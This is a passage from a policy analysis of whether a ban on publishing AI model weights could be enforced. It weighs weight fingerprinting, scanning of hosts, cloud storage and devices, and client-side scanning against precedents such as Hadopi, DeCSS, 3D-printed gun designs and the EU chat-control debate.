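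Even a close match between two models can be disputed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) set off a dispute over whether Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A measure of the two models' weights correlated at 0.927, while unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also tested the measure on known descendants, such as a Llama model that Nvidia had trained further, and found that parent and descendant had virtually identical curves. Huawei denied the claim, the online analysis was taken down, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations. A government that prosecuted people on such evidence would need a laboratory that both sides could trust.

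All these methods also need a suspect model to test. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, leaves the search for suspicious models outside its scope and notes that investigators may have to rely on clues such as similar performance or size. Fingerprinting can therefore confirm that a file is forbidden only after an enforcer gains access to it.

### Public hosts

Copies are easiest to access on public sites such as Hugging Face, where a scan would examine only material that people have chosen to publish. modelDNA takes about two minutes per model, so 100 ordinary computers could scan 2.9 million repositories in roughly 40 days.

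A host would need a much larger test of the tool, or a person to check each match, before it started deleting files. The tool raised no false alarms in 107 attempts, but that is too few to show that it never does. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.8%, about one such test in twenty would still come out clean, and a scan of 2.9 million repositories would wrongly flag about 81,000. The real figure may be far lower.

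American hosts handle copyright mostly by waiting for complaints. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that a service is not liable for what its users upload if it follows the notice-and-takedown rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A user who thinks a removal was mistaken can object. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner sues.

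A publication ban could use the same procedure, but it would need a different legal basis. Copyright complaints come from the owner, and a developer that deliberately released its weights would have no reason to complain. Lawmakers would have to authorise a regulator to send the notices instead. They would also have to create an appeals process, especially if one notice could again cover 403 repositories after a check of only some of them.

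Such a system would still miss websites in countries outside the agreement and derivatives that match no fingerprint. But it would make banned models much harder for casual users to find, without monitoring private files.

### Private cloud storage

Many people also keep files in private online accounts. The storage provider often holds the keys to these accounts and could scan them as a public host could, although it couldn't read files that customers had encrypted before uploading. To find a few copies of a banned model, the provider would have to examine all its customers' files, which is general monitoring.

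Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms at this scale. Suppose providers scan a billion files a day and 100 of them contain forbidden weights. A detector that finds 99% of forbidden files and wrongly flags one innocent file in 100,000 would flag 99 forbidden files and about 10,000 innocent ones each day. Fewer than one flagged file in 100 would be forbidden, and over a year the system would flag more than 3.6 million innocent files.

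Exact hash matching largely avoids this problem, since it almost never flags the wrong file. The false alarms come from looser tests, which are the only ones that can catch modified copies. An enforcer therefore has to choose between missing those copies and casting suspicion on innocent people.

Providers could reduce the false alarms by running a second test on every flagged file. If the two tests had the same error rate and made errors independently, both would flag only about one innocent file every ten days. In practice, a file that one test wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. The hardest cases might be lawful models that are closely related to a banned one. Bin Adil and Aamir describe derivatives that match two closely related versions of Mistral equally well, which their tool reports as a tie. If a ban covered only one of the two versions, the tool could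 not show whether the file was legal.

A scanner could also skip files that are obviously not models. Safetensors, a common format for weights, begins with a header that lists the model's components, and a scanner can read it without opening the rest of the file. This would rule out most photographs and documents immediately, and the remaining false alarms would mainly affect people who store other AI models. Privacy would improve, but the scanner would still read the beginning of everybody's files, and it could not read the header of a model in an encrypted backup.

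### Peer-to-peer networks

Publicly advertised torrents are easier to monitor than private storage. Computers that exchange pieces of a file have to know each other's internet addresses, so an investigator can join the exchange, record the addresses, and ask internet providers for the names of the customers using them. This exposes only people sharing that file. Copyright owners have long used this technique, with mixed results.

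An IP address identifies a connection, not a person, and several people may share it. Some users also hide their address by routing traffic through an intermediary. Investigators do not see exchanges within a private group or copies that people hand over on a drive. Even monitoring all traffic would reveal little about an encrypted transfer beyond the amount of data and the addresses at each end.

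A very large model might stand out by its size alone. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, gives 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes. Sending them would take about 3.5 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or almost a day and a half at 100 megabits a second.

Even so, 1.56 terabytes is only about as much data as 200 hours of high-quality streamed video. A household that watched films and backed up its computers could use that much in a month. An alarm triggered by data volume would therefore flag many innocent people and miss most small models. The quantised copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir tested is 4.4 gigabytes, about the size of a film, and would take 35 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second.

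A model's size also does little to slow its spread if many people want it. If each person with Kimi K3 sent one copy at a time at 1 gigabit a second, the number of copies would double every three and a half hours, and one copy would become more than 8,000 in under two days. Many home connections upload more slowly, but peer-to-peer software makes up some of the difference by letting people pass on pieces before they have the whole file. Enforcement that starts weeks after a leak would have to deal with copies in many places.

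Storage costs may be a bigger obstacle. The page for *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* includes a request for donations and a complaint that large models are expensive to host. At 2.5 bits per weight, even this smaller version would take up about 875 gigabytes. Volunteers may well let copies of a giant model disappear once a newer one replaces it, but a 4-gigabyte file costs almost nothing to keep.

### Encrypted messages

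In an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender and the recipient can read what they exchange. The company running the service may see who contacts whom, when, and roughly how much data they send. It can't compute the hash of an attachment, because it never has the readable file.

A full-size copy of Kimi K3 would be awkward to send this way. Messaging apps commonly limit the size of attachments, and with a 2-gigabyte limit the model would have to be split into 780 of them. Small models would be much easier to send. People could also send a link to a copy stored elsewhere, in a short message that looks like any other to someone who can't read its contents.

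To detect banned weights sent through an encrypted messaging app, the enforcer would have to check files before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. This check on the user's own device, called client-side scanning, would open everyone's private attachments to inspection, including those of people who have never used an AI model. A hash list would limit what the software looks for, but it would catch only exact copies. If the software also looked for derivatives, it would raise false alarms about private messages, just as scans of stored files would about those files.

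### Personal devices

Scanning software on a personal computer could see every file the owner can open, and it could recognise a banned model without much difficulty. A fingerprint made by the tool modelDNA takes up about 1.5 megabytes, and the tool's reference database of 37 models takes up 57 megabytes. The scan runs on an ordinary laptop. An operating system could therefore include fingerprints of hundreds of banned models without containing any of their weights.

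It would be hard to get the scanning software onto every device and keep it there. A government would have to require operating system makers to install it and prevent owners from removing it. But people can replace the operating system on most PCs, and the software can't scan a drive until someone plugs it in. Everyone who left the software in place would still have their files inspected.

Businesses are easier to identify than households. Willison noted that seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, on the day Moonshot released it. A government could order such companies to stop and inspect those that refused. Companies that run a model only for their own staff are harder to identify from outside. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, a July 2026 report, says American officials acknowledged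 they could not realistically remove or block Chinese models that companies had already downloaded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called a ban on those models "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available online. A global ban would face the same problem with copies of weights published before it began.

Notebookcheck, a hardware review site, gives a server with 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips as an example of the equipment needed to run the full Kimi K3. That is slightly less than the size of the published files, so even this machine would probably have to keep part of the model in ordinary memory. Someone could easily store Kimi K3 on a cheap drive but be unable to run it at full size. Such a copy would be very hard to find, but it would do little harm until its owner gained access to a suitable machine or drastically compressed the model.

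An enforcer might also detect a model from what its user publishes, without searching the user's computer. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version of their test that works on text alone, such as the posts of a suspected social media bot. It can identify the model from a few hundred tokens, but the tester has to repeat the last part of the original training several times, with the data in a different order. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, repeating 1% of the training once would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require advance approval. Another version takes less compute because it avoids retraining, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Either version might help investigate a known propaganda account, but neither would reveal someone who uses a model privately.

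Even very thorough monitoring would probably leave some copies behind. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a banned model, and the enforcer has a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. About 100 copies would survive, and any of them could be copied again. To have even a 50% chance of removing every copy, the enforcer would need about a 99.993% chance of finding each one.

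## What happened when governments tried to stop other files from spreading?

For more than 25 years, governments and copyright owners have tried to stop people from sharing files such as films, music, software that unlocks DVDs, gun designs, and AI models made to generate child sexual abuse images. No campaign against a widely shared file removed every copy, but several changed what ordinary people did. Most needed far less surveillance than critics predict a ban on publishing weights would need.

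### France's warnings to file-sharers

In 2009 France passed a law against sharing films and music over peer-to-peer networks, known as Hadopi after the agency that enforced it. Copyright owners' investigators collected file-sharers' internet addresses and passed them to the agency, which asked internet providers for the customers' names. The first two detections led to warnings, and only a third could lead to legal action (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014). A court could then impose a fine and, until 2013, suspend the person's internet connection.

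The system didn't inspect everyone's traffic, but it did identify a great many people. Iptegrity's *Hadopi turns three*, an article on a website about internet policy, gives figures for roughly the first three years:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses matched to a customer | 6.7 million |
| First warnings | 1.9 million |
| Second warnings | 186,453 |
| Cases the agency considered sending to court | 663 |
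| Cases sent to court | 51 |
| Disconnections ordered | 1, for 15 days |

Providers could not match another 920,000 addresses, 12% of the total, to customers. The agency blamed this on several customers sharing one address. Providers matched about 130,000 addresses to customers for every case that went to court.

The agency later sent more cases to court. TorrentFreak (2017), a news site about file-sharing, reports 889 referrals in the year to June 2017, up from 684 the year before. But seven years of enforcement led to nine million warnings and only 189 convictions. TorrentFreak (2020) reports that by 2020 the agency had brought in €87,000 in fines and cost the public €82 million.

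Fines are a poor measure of success, though, because the warnings were supposed to make prosecutions unnecessary. In a report on Vie publique, a French government website, the agency estimates that piracy costs the audiovisual industry nearly €1 billion a year. If that figure is right, cutting those losses by 1% would have more than paid for the agency.

Researchers disagree about whether France's Hadopi law reduced illegal file-sharing. According to the agency's own figures, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 95% of people who received a first warning needed no further action, as did 98% of those who received a third. But this shows only that the agency didn't catch them again, and some may have moved away from the peer-to-peer networks it monitored. Iptegrity's *Hadopi* cites audience figures in which the number of French file-sharers fell from 4.5 million to 3 million during 2011, while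 visits to streaming sites rose from 6.5 million to 8.3 million. Streaming was already overtaking file-sharing when the first warnings went out, so the law may not explain the whole shift. According to a study by Rebecca Giblin, summarised in Monica H's *Giblin(2014) Evaluating Graduated Response* (2015), France Telecom also reportedly noticed a marked increase in encrypted traffic soon after the law took effect.

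Arnold and colleagues analysed a survey of French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect from the law. People who knew more about the law and about other sources of pirated files tended to switch to channels that the agency didn't monitor. A theoretical paper, *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, finds that a higher chance of detection can increase piracy, and that only heavier punishment reliably reduces it.

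Sales data are more favourable to the law. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries, and estimated in 2014 that the law had raised French sales of songs by 22.5% and of albums by 25%. The increase began while the French were still debating the law, before the agency had sent any warnings, so publicity may have mattered more than monitoring. The survey and the sales data are compatible if casual pirates started buying music while committed ones found another source. A ban on publishing weights might likewise deter casual users but not committed ones.

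### Blocking websites

Governments can also act against the sites that supply pirated files, an approach Penard (2014) classes as a supply-side intervention. This doesn't require anyone to identify individual users, and there is fairly good evidence that it works. American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a huge file-hosting site, in 2012, and Danaher and Smith estimated that this raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%.

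British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. Danaher and colleagues found that the effect depended on how many sites the courts blocked at once. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not noticeably increase the use of paid services, because people went to other piracy sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 increased affected users' visits to paid streaming services by about 12%. Similarly, removing a banned model from Hugging Face alone might achieve little if several other large sites still offered it.

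Italy's Piracy Shield has caused more collateral damage. Since February 2024, it has let broadcasters and sports leagues submit the addresses of illegal streams, mostly of football matches. Internet providers must block those addresses within 30 minutes, and no court checks them first. Many unrelated websites can share one IP address, so blocking it can take all of them offline. In October 2024, the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, which stopped people across Italy from downloading their own documents. *90th Minute* (2025), by Raffaele Sommese and colleagues, found that the system had blocked hundreds of legitimate websites, while illegal streamers evaded it by moving to new addresses.

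More careful blocking does less damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined how many websites share the addresses on several widely used security block lists, and concluded that the best current lists cause minimal collateral damage. Most of those lists target hackers and spammers, and their compilers have more time than Italy, which blocks quickly because a live match loses most of its value within two hours. Weights stay useful for months, so an enforcer would have time to check an address before blocking it, although more people would download the file in the meantime.

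### A DVD program and a 16-byte key

Attempts to suppress short software secrets went much worse. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a program that removes copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued websites that posted it. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing or linking to the program, and an appeals court upheld the order even though it accepted that code is speech.

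The lawsuits made the program famous. Protesters printed it on T-shirts, turned it into a poem and found a prime number whose digits encoded it. Two programmers from MIT wrote a 472-byte version, short enough to fit in an email signature. Norwegian police searched Johansen's home and prosecutors put him on trial, but courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

The same thing happened faster in 2007. The organisation that licensed AACS, the copy protection for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, demanded that websites remove a 16-byte key that could help decrypt many of the discs. The news site Digg deleted posts containing the key, and its users flooded the site with more until its founder gave in and published the key himself. A Google search for the key returned about 9,400 results on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

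Both campaigns monitored little more than public websites, and neither stopped people from copying discs. But the law kept copying software out of ordinary shops. 321 Studios, which sold a popular DVD-copying program, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop, and RealNetworks had to withdraw a similar product in 2008. Anyone could still find a free program online, but they had to go looking for it. The AACS organisation could also revoke the leaked key, which a developer can't do with published weights. Newer discs then used a different key, although hackers soon found that one too.

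A useful model is too long to print on a T-shirt. In hexadecimal, the 4.4-gigabyte copy of Mistral-7B mentioned earlier would fill nearly three million pages. A link to a torrent fits on one line, however, and the French company Mistral announced some of its models in 2023 by posting little else. If a government tried to suppress such a link, protesters could repeat it as easily as they repeated the AACS key. But the link would work only while somebody was sharing the file, and sharing a terabyte takes far more effort than pasting 16 bytes into a comment.

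### Gun designs

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published the design files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down because publishing them might violate arms-export rules. The group complied, but by then other people had put copies on The Pirate Bay. In 2018 the government agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files again, but several states won a court order to prevent it.

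The harm the files caused is hard to measure. According to a Justice Department report cited by PBS, federal authorities counted about 1,600 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report gave no figure for how many came from 3D printers, and many people build such guns from kits of ready-made parts instead. Kits have identifiable sellers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as firearms.

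According to News From The States, Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington tightened their rules on 3D-printed guns or guns without serial numbers in 2026, and some of the new laws limit the distribution of design files.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have gone further and passed laws that could make 3D printers check what their owners print. This is the closest existing parallel to making personal computers search for banned weights. Software would compare every design someone sends to the printer with a digital library of gun parts and reject anything similar (Fortune, 2026).

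A New York bill introduced in 2025 would have required background checks on people who buy printers capable of making guns. The state's 2026 law focuses on the printer instead. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* says that New York is the first state to enact such a rule, and that manufacturers may add the blocking software to printers for every market if New York and California both require it.

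| State | Measure | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S9005-C/A10005-C: printers must screen designs | Signed in May; a working group is to decide whether the technology is feasible, and the duty would start in 2029 or later |
| California | AB 2047: printers must screen designs | Signed on 26 September; the duty depends on an industry standard that does not yet exist |
| Washington | HB 2321: a similar screening proposal | No screening requirement, though the state passed other rules on untraceable guns |
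| Colorado | Tighter rules on 3D-printed or untraceable guns | Enacted, without a screening requirement |
| Minnesota | A proposal to regulate 3D-printed guns | Failed |

California's bill became much weaker before it passed. Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026) reported that the original version would have banned the sale of any 3D printer not on a state list of approved models. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), on the trade site 3DPrint.com, legislators removed the compulsory list and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

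Under the final law, the sales restriction depends on ASTM International, an organisation that writes technical standards. California's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. If it has, and the department judges that the standard shows the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue rules, and the restriction begins a year after that. If a standard were ready in July 2027, and the department approved it immediately but took the full two years to issue rules, the restriction could begin in mid-2030. If ASTM publishes nothing suitable by July 2029, the department no longer has to check, and the restriction may never begin.

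Even then, the law would not apply to printers that people already own, and the software might mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). Security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the whole approach will fail. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, he compares it to digital rights management, the technology that tries to stop general-purpose computers from copying films and music. Many printers run open-source control software, which a determined owner can replace.

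Weights would be easier than guns to recognise but harder to control. Fingerprinting can identify most of a model's direct descendants, whereas a plain metal tube might be a gun barrel or part of a bicycle pump. But a 3D printer does only one job, so there is an obvious point at which its software can check the design. Computers have thousands of uses, and their owners can easily keep a model where a scanner can't reach it. Two large states were willing in principle to require screening on privately owned printers, but neither has shown that it works.

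### Britain's ban on abuse-image models

Britain has already passed a law against possessing certain AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", defined as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can include a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

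The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do, not on how capable the model is. Offenders often start with an ordinary image model and train it on abuse images or photographs of a particular child. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the law is aimed at these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. The sections creating the offence contain no general exemption for developers, whose protection therefore depends mainly on how courts interpret "made or adapted". A ban on publishing powerful models would have to work differently because it would cover models built for lawful purposes.

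The law also gives people who possess a generator a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Internet providers that merely carry the data commit no offence. A hosting company also commits no offence if it didn't know that a user had uploaded a generator and promptly removed it on finding out. These provisions give hosts a reason to respond to reports without requiring them to scan every file.

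Section 72 did not start automatically when the Act became law on 29 April 2026, so no one could be prosecuted under it at that point. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves the start date to the Home Secretary, with separate decisions for the equivalent offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that only certain parts of the Act started on 29 June. An official copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* from 25 August still marked all three versions of the offence as not in force. Police have since received the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which gives guidance on separate new offences concerning software that creates fake intimate images.

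Prosecutors can already charge people over AI-generated child abuse images without a law against the models. In 2024, for example, a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images.

The Act's search powers are narrow too. Border officers who reasonably suspect that a device contains child sexual abuse material can require the traveller to unlock it. Software then compares the files with a police database of known images, which takes about 15 seconds. According to the factsheet, the software doesn't look for anything else, so it would miss a newly trained model. A traveller who refuses without reasonable cause commits an offence, and officers can seize the device and examine all of it.

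During trials of the scan, over 80% of the people asked consented. Officers examined 44 devices with consent, and about 31 of them (70%) yielded useful intelligence. About a third of that intelligence was relevant to child protection. The sample is small and the factsheet omits how officers chose whom to ask, so we can't infer much from the results about what a scan of ordinary travellers would find.

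The new offence is too recent to have affected the growth in AI-generated abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The factsheet describes this as an increase of 26,385%, which implies only 13 the year before. IWF (2026) also reports finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from more searching, but it occurred even though making and possessing the images were already illegal in Britain.

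### How weights compare with these files

Whether a government can suppress a file depends partly on its size, how many people want it and what they need to use it. Failure matters more when one remaining copy can do more harm.

| File | Typical size | Who wants it | What they need to use it | Harm from one surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or album | Under 100 megabytes to several gigabytes | Millions of people | A phone or computer | Some lost sales |
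| DeCSS or the AACS key | 16 bytes for the key; under 500 for the shortest DeCSS | People who copy discs, and protesters | A computer with a disc drive | More pirated films |
| Gun design | Usually megabytes | Hobbyists and some criminals | A 3D printer and often some metal parts | Untraceable guns, each of which can kill several people |
| Abuse-image model | Often under 10 gigabytes | Sex offenders | A computer with a good graphics card | Unlimited abuse images, including of real children |
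| Small language model | 4.4 gigabytes for a compressed Mistral-7B | Many lawful users | A laptop | Depends on what the model can do |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | Companies, researchers and some hobbyists | A server with specialised chips | Depends on what the model can do and how many people its owner serves |

A small model is most like a film, because it is easy to store and many law-abiding people want it. The evidence on piracy suggests that blocking the main sources would lead many of them to switch to legal alternatives. Model users might switch more readily than film fans did, because many lawful models are free, while legal copies of films usually cost money. A model with a unique and valuable ability would be harder to replace.

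Kimi K3 differs from all the other files in the table because few people could run it at home. France had to deal with millions of households, but most of the serious users of a model this large would be businesses with expensive equipment and something to lose in court.

These cases are least comparable to a model that could help one person kill thousands. Hadopi could increase music sales even if most file-sharers went unpunished, and Britain can usefully prosecute some owners of abuse-image models without finding them all. None of these governments had to find every copy to prevent a catastrophe, so these cases include no example of a state doing so, with or without mass surveillance.

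## What would enforcement cost encryption, anonymity and private use of AI?

No government searched everyone's private files in the campaigns against films, gun designs or abuse-image models. A government that wanted to find nearly every copy of a banned model would have to go further, and this would harm many people who have never downloaded one. Encryption would protect their messages and backups less well, and they might have to identify themselves before publishing or downloading software. Even a ban that avoided both problems would deprive people of a private way to use AI, because those who run a model on their own computer don't have to send their questions to an outside company.

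### How client-side scanning works

Client-side scanning leaves end-to-end encryption in place and checks files on the user's own device, where they are still readable. A system that looks for known files works roughly like this:

1. An organisation that holds the forbidden files computes a hash of each one and gives the hashes to the maker of an app or operating system.
2. The maker puts the list on every user's device, usually in scrambled form.
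3. Whenever a user sends or stores a file, the device computes its hash and compares it with the list.
4. If the hashes match, the device blocks the file or sends the company a report.
5. A reviewer checks the report and may pass it to the police.

An ordinary hash would miss a photo that someone had resized, so scanners use perceptual hashes, which still match after small changes to an image (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, *Bugs in our Pockets*, 2021). The model fingerprints described earlier do the same for weights.

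In August 2021, Apple announced a system of this kind to find known child abuse images among the photos that iPhone owners uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. In *YASM (Yet Another Surveillance Mechanism)*, Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) describe Apple as the only company to have published the proofs behind its design. The phone would check each photo through private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted voucher containing a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the vouchers only after an account reached about 30 matches, and an employee would look at the copies before reporting anyone.

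The threshold relied on a method called secret sharing. The key to an account's vouchers is like the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo gives Apple one more point on the curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. With a threshold of 30, the curve is a polynomial of degree 29, so Apple learns nothing about the key until it has 30 points. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

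Outsiders found weaknesses within two weeks. A developer using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar extracted the hash function, NeuralHash, from Apple's software and published it, and others soon produced two different images with the same hash. Ludvigsen and colleagues cite later experiments in which attacks on NeuralHash succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Apple postponed the plan that September. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) records that Apple abandoned it in December 2022.

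Apple's safeguards would be hard to keep in a search for model weights. An iPhone owner could avoid the scan by not backing up photos to iCloud. Someone hiding a banned model would do the same, so an effective scanner would have to search the whole disk. Apple's threshold for the number of matches would also be of little use, because a collector of abuse images may have hundreds of them, while someone hiding a model needs only one copy. The scanner could require matches in many layers of the same file, but a legal model related to the banned one might match in all of them. A false alarm would at least expose less about the person reported, since the report could contain a small fingerprint of the model instead of a private photo.

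Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, reject client-side scanning entirely. The group includes Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of public-key cryptography, and Bruce Schneier, the critic of gun-blocking printers. They call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and argue that the law should treat it like wiretapping. Unlike antivirus software, which examines files for the owner's benefit, client-side scanning works against the owner. It also gives criminals and hostile states one more program to attack on every phone.

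Their other main worry is that the scanning will expand to other material. Only a policy decision would limit the list to abuse images, and users could not check what was on it. A software update could extend the search from pictures to text or video. They expect courts to order searches for intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners to ask for similar searches.

Secret lists would be less of a problem for model weights. A government could publish the names of banned models and let independent laboratories recompute the fingerprints, whereas few people may lawfully look at the images behind a list of abuse hashes. But the danger of scanning being expanded to other files would be greater than under Apple's plan. Once every computer has software that searches the whole disk for one kind of file, a government that wants to find a leaked document or a forbidden encryption program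 only has to add its fingerprint to the list.

### Chat control

European politicians have argued about scanning private messages for child sexual abuse since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics nicknamed chat control. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that, under the proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a company to scan its users' messages for abuse images for up to 24 months, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, for up to 12 months. The orders could cover encrypted services, which would have needed client-side scanning to comply. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament rejected this part of the plan, as did national governments after years of negotiation.

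The dispute is now mostly about voluntary scanning. EU privacy law normally stops messaging companies from inspecting their users' conversations, but a temporary exemption allows them to look for abuse material. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and in July the EU restored it until April 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover messages that the phone has not yet encrypted, so they rule out client-side scanning, which the previous exemption had permitted, according to Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

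Negotiators are also writing permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 they had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. Then a leaked document showed that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the national governments, wanted to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could allow client-side scanning. Parliament wanted companies to search only the messages of particular suspects, only for known images, and only with a judge's approval. The two sides still disagreed on 2 December, six days before their planned final session.

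People who defend scanning argue that it helps abused children. The July regulation describes voluntary scanning as valuable for identifying and rescuing victims and for investigating offenders. When the exemption was about to lapse, Catherine de Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, stressed how important the resulting reports were to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation says the technology for recognising known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, said the problem was too large for companies to search only individual suspects, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

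More than 600 researchers from 34 countries took the opposite view in an open letter that December. In the letter, quoted by TechRadar, they warned that nobody can yet build a detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. They compared client-side scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. The July regulation itself states that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users.

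Accuracy would be less of an obstacle for model weights, because software can recognise a copied model more reliably than it can recognise grooming. But the defenders' main argument is that one detected photo can lead the police to a child who needs help. That would not apply to models, because detecting one copy usually leaves thousands of others in circulation. A government would need a different justification for the same intrusion, such as a serious chance of preventing a catastrophe. In Europe it would also need new legislation, because the exemption allows companies to scan only for child sexual abuse.

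### Identity checks

Enforcement could damage anonymity without interfering with encryption. For example, a law might require hosting platforms to check the identity of everyone who uploads a model. A stricter law might extend the check to downloads, so police could find everyone who had downloaded a model before the government banned it.

Such checks would defeat the tools people use to stay anonymous. Tor passes a user's traffic through several volunteers' computers, so that no single computer can link the user to the site they are visiting. A VPN sends traffic through one company's servers, so that the company's address appears to websites instead of the user's. Neither can hide a user's identity from a platform that requires a passport to log in. The platform could let verified users use a pseudonym publicly, but it would still hold their real names, which a court could order it to hand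 over or a hacker could steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to prove the users' age.

Some of the developers affected would depend on a pseudonym for their work. Asuhariet Ygvar published Apple's hash function under that pseudonym, without giving Apple a name to sue. Other developers may want to hide an unpaid project from an employer, or may live under a government that punishes people for working on privacy software. Most would have nothing to do with powerful AI, since only a tiny share of Hugging Face's users could train a model close to the proposed thresholds.

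Identity checks would also spread if they were easy to evade. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography and some other content in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of the download charts, and Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups had increased by more than 1,400%. Six months later the House of Lords voted for a measure to stop companies from providing VPNs to children. If one country hosted AI models without identity checks, other governments would have a similar reason to restrict the tools people used to reach them. A ban that every country enforced would reduce that pressure, because VPN users would have no more permissive country to connect through.

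A hosting platform, however, can detect banned files without identifying uploaders. It can compare each public upload with its list of fingerprints and remove the matches. Checking identities mainly helps the police to punish the uploader afterwards. Lawmakers who wanted only to keep banned models off the main websites could therefore leave most uploaders anonymous. They could require identification from the few companies that train models above the threshold, whose identities are generally known already.

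### Prosecuting people who write privacy tools

A ban might also create liability for people who never handle banned weights but write software that helps others do so. The best-known recent example of this kind of liability involves Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program called a mixer. Ethereum payments are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can follow their money. Tornado Cash makes this harder by having users pay a standard amount into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which. If a thousand people have deposited the same amount, an observer can't tell which of them is making a given withdrawal.

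Thieves used the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, and so did people who wanted to donate without showing strangers their savings. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. GitHub then removed the source code and suspended the developers' accounts. A month later, the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning self-running programs that nobody could own or control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

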